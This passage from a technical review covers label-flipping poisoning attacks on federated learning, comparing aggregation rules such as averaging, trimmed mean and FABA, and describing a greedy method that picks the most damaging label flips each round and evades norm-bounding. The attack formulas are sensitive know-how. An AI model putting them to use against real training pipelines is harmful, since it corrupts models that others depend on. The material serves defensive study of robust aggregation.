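| Very different | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

When the clients' data differed greatly, averaging gave the highest accuracy under attack, even though the attack lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, more than it did for any other rule. Averaging still led because the other rules were less accurate even without an attack. The trimmed mean was 14 points behind averaging when no labels were flipped.

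In the middle case, averaging did 11 points worse than FABA and LFighter when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, but slightly better when the client flipped 40% of them. The paper's title is therefore too general, and Peng and colleagues recommend averaging only if the data vary enough or the flips are weak enough.

They found the same advantage for averaging on CIFAR-10 when each client had one class, and it mostly held with two or three poisoned clients out of ten. In that test, a poisoned client has all the examples of its class, so the model can't learn the class from any other client. With one poisoned client, even a perfect aggregation rule could reach only about 90% accuracy.

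Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, also report that existing robust rules cope with label flipping when clients have similar data but fail when the data differ. Their defence still selects among clients, but it gives the server a small clean dataset. The server finds the classes on which the shared model does badly and uses only the clients whose own models do well on those classes. This avoids treating every unusual client as suspicious, provided the server can obtain clean data for every class.

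### Choosing the most damaging flips

In most of these tests, the malicious clients flip labels by a fixed recipe. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi instead choose the flips afresh in every round. Let $g$ be the gradient that the honest labels would give and $\tilde g$ the one that the poisoned labels give. The attacker wants to minimise

$$\langle g, \tilde{g} \rangle,$$

so that the training step helps the honest goal as little as possible, or even works against it. The attacker has access to a share $k$ of the examples and can flip a share $b$ of those.

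In softmax regression, each flip contributes separately to this quantity. If $g_c$ is the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $c$, changing the label of $x$ from $y$ to $c$ lowers the objective in proportion to

$$\langle g_c, x \rangle - \langle g_y, x \rangle.$$

An honest training step would change the model's score for class $c$ on this picture in proportion to $-\langle g_c, x\rangle$. The attacker therefore picks the class whose score honest training would lower the most. It computes the gain from flipping the label of each picture it controls, then flips the labels with the largest gains until the budget runs out.

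This greedy choice is exactly optimal for a single round under plain averaging. The attacker only has to make one number small, which is much easier than finding preference labels whose effects add up to a chosen vector. But the best flips in each round don't necessarily do the most damage over a whole training run.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. The attacker also gained more from access to more examples than from permission to flip a larger share of a few examples. For instance, an attacker that can flip 80 labels in a batch of 1,600 can choose the 80 most damaging if it has access to 800 examples, but has to flip them all if it has access to only 80.

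The attacker in these tests can only flip labels, but it reads the model's parameters and gradients in every round and recalculates its flips before the server's next step. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this combination from their list of realistic threats because, they argue, an attacker with such access would write the updates directly. The combination makes more sense for someone who can see the model but can edit only a database of labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker with less knowledge could train a surrogate model on the examples it controls, though they expect this to work less well.

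### Approaching the damage of crafted updates

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested their flips against the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean, and compared them with an update attack called "Little is Enough". There were 100 clients with 16 pictures each per round, and the model was a small network with two layers. For each parameter, the update attack sends

$$\mu - 3\sigma\,\operatorname{sign}(\mu),$$

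where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' gradients. The greedy flips came close to the damage of this attack under both rules, while random flips did less.

The comparison favors the label flipper. It matches the share of flipped labels with the share of malicious clients, so it compares flipping 10% of labels with controlling 10% of clients. But someone who flips a fifth of the labels under their control needs access to half of all the data to reach 10%. The tests also went up to 45%, while the trimmed mean dropped only the top and bottom 10% of values and can't be expected to withstand more than that. Shejwalkar and colleagues also describe later update attacks that do better than "Little is Enough" by adapting to the aggregation rule.

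Even so, a robust rule plausibly narrows the gap. Under plain averaging, a client that writes its own updates can send a vector of any length, so its advantage over a label flipper is unlimited. Under a median or trimmed mean, such a client gains little from extreme values, so "Little is Enough" keeps its updates within a few standard deviations of the honest ones. A label flipper's updates already look normal. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's tests, the average length of these updates was within 3% of that of honest updates, so norm-bounding would hardly affect them.

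These results are compatible with those of Peng and colleagues, who compare aggregation rules under the same attack, whereas El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compare attacks under the same rule. The limit $A$ applies to any choice of labels, including the greedy one, but the disturbance it allows can still be large. If 30% of the clients are poisoned, the average can differ from the honest gradient by up to $0.3A$ in every round, and the greedy attacker chooses labels that push this error in a harmful direction.

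El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also used different data. They gave all clients similar data, so $\xi$ should be small and, in theory, robust rules should do better than averaging. The flips probably still did damage under those rules because each client computed its gradient from only 16 pictures, which makes even honest updates vary widely. Peng and colleagues note that in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, this variation adds a separate, lasting error under a robust rule.

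Peng and colleagues tested one attack that adapts to the model, in which the poisoned client gives every picture the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. Averaging still performed better when each client had a single class. The greedy flips might be harder to withstand. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect data that varies between clients to make their attack easier, but they tested it only on clients with similar data.
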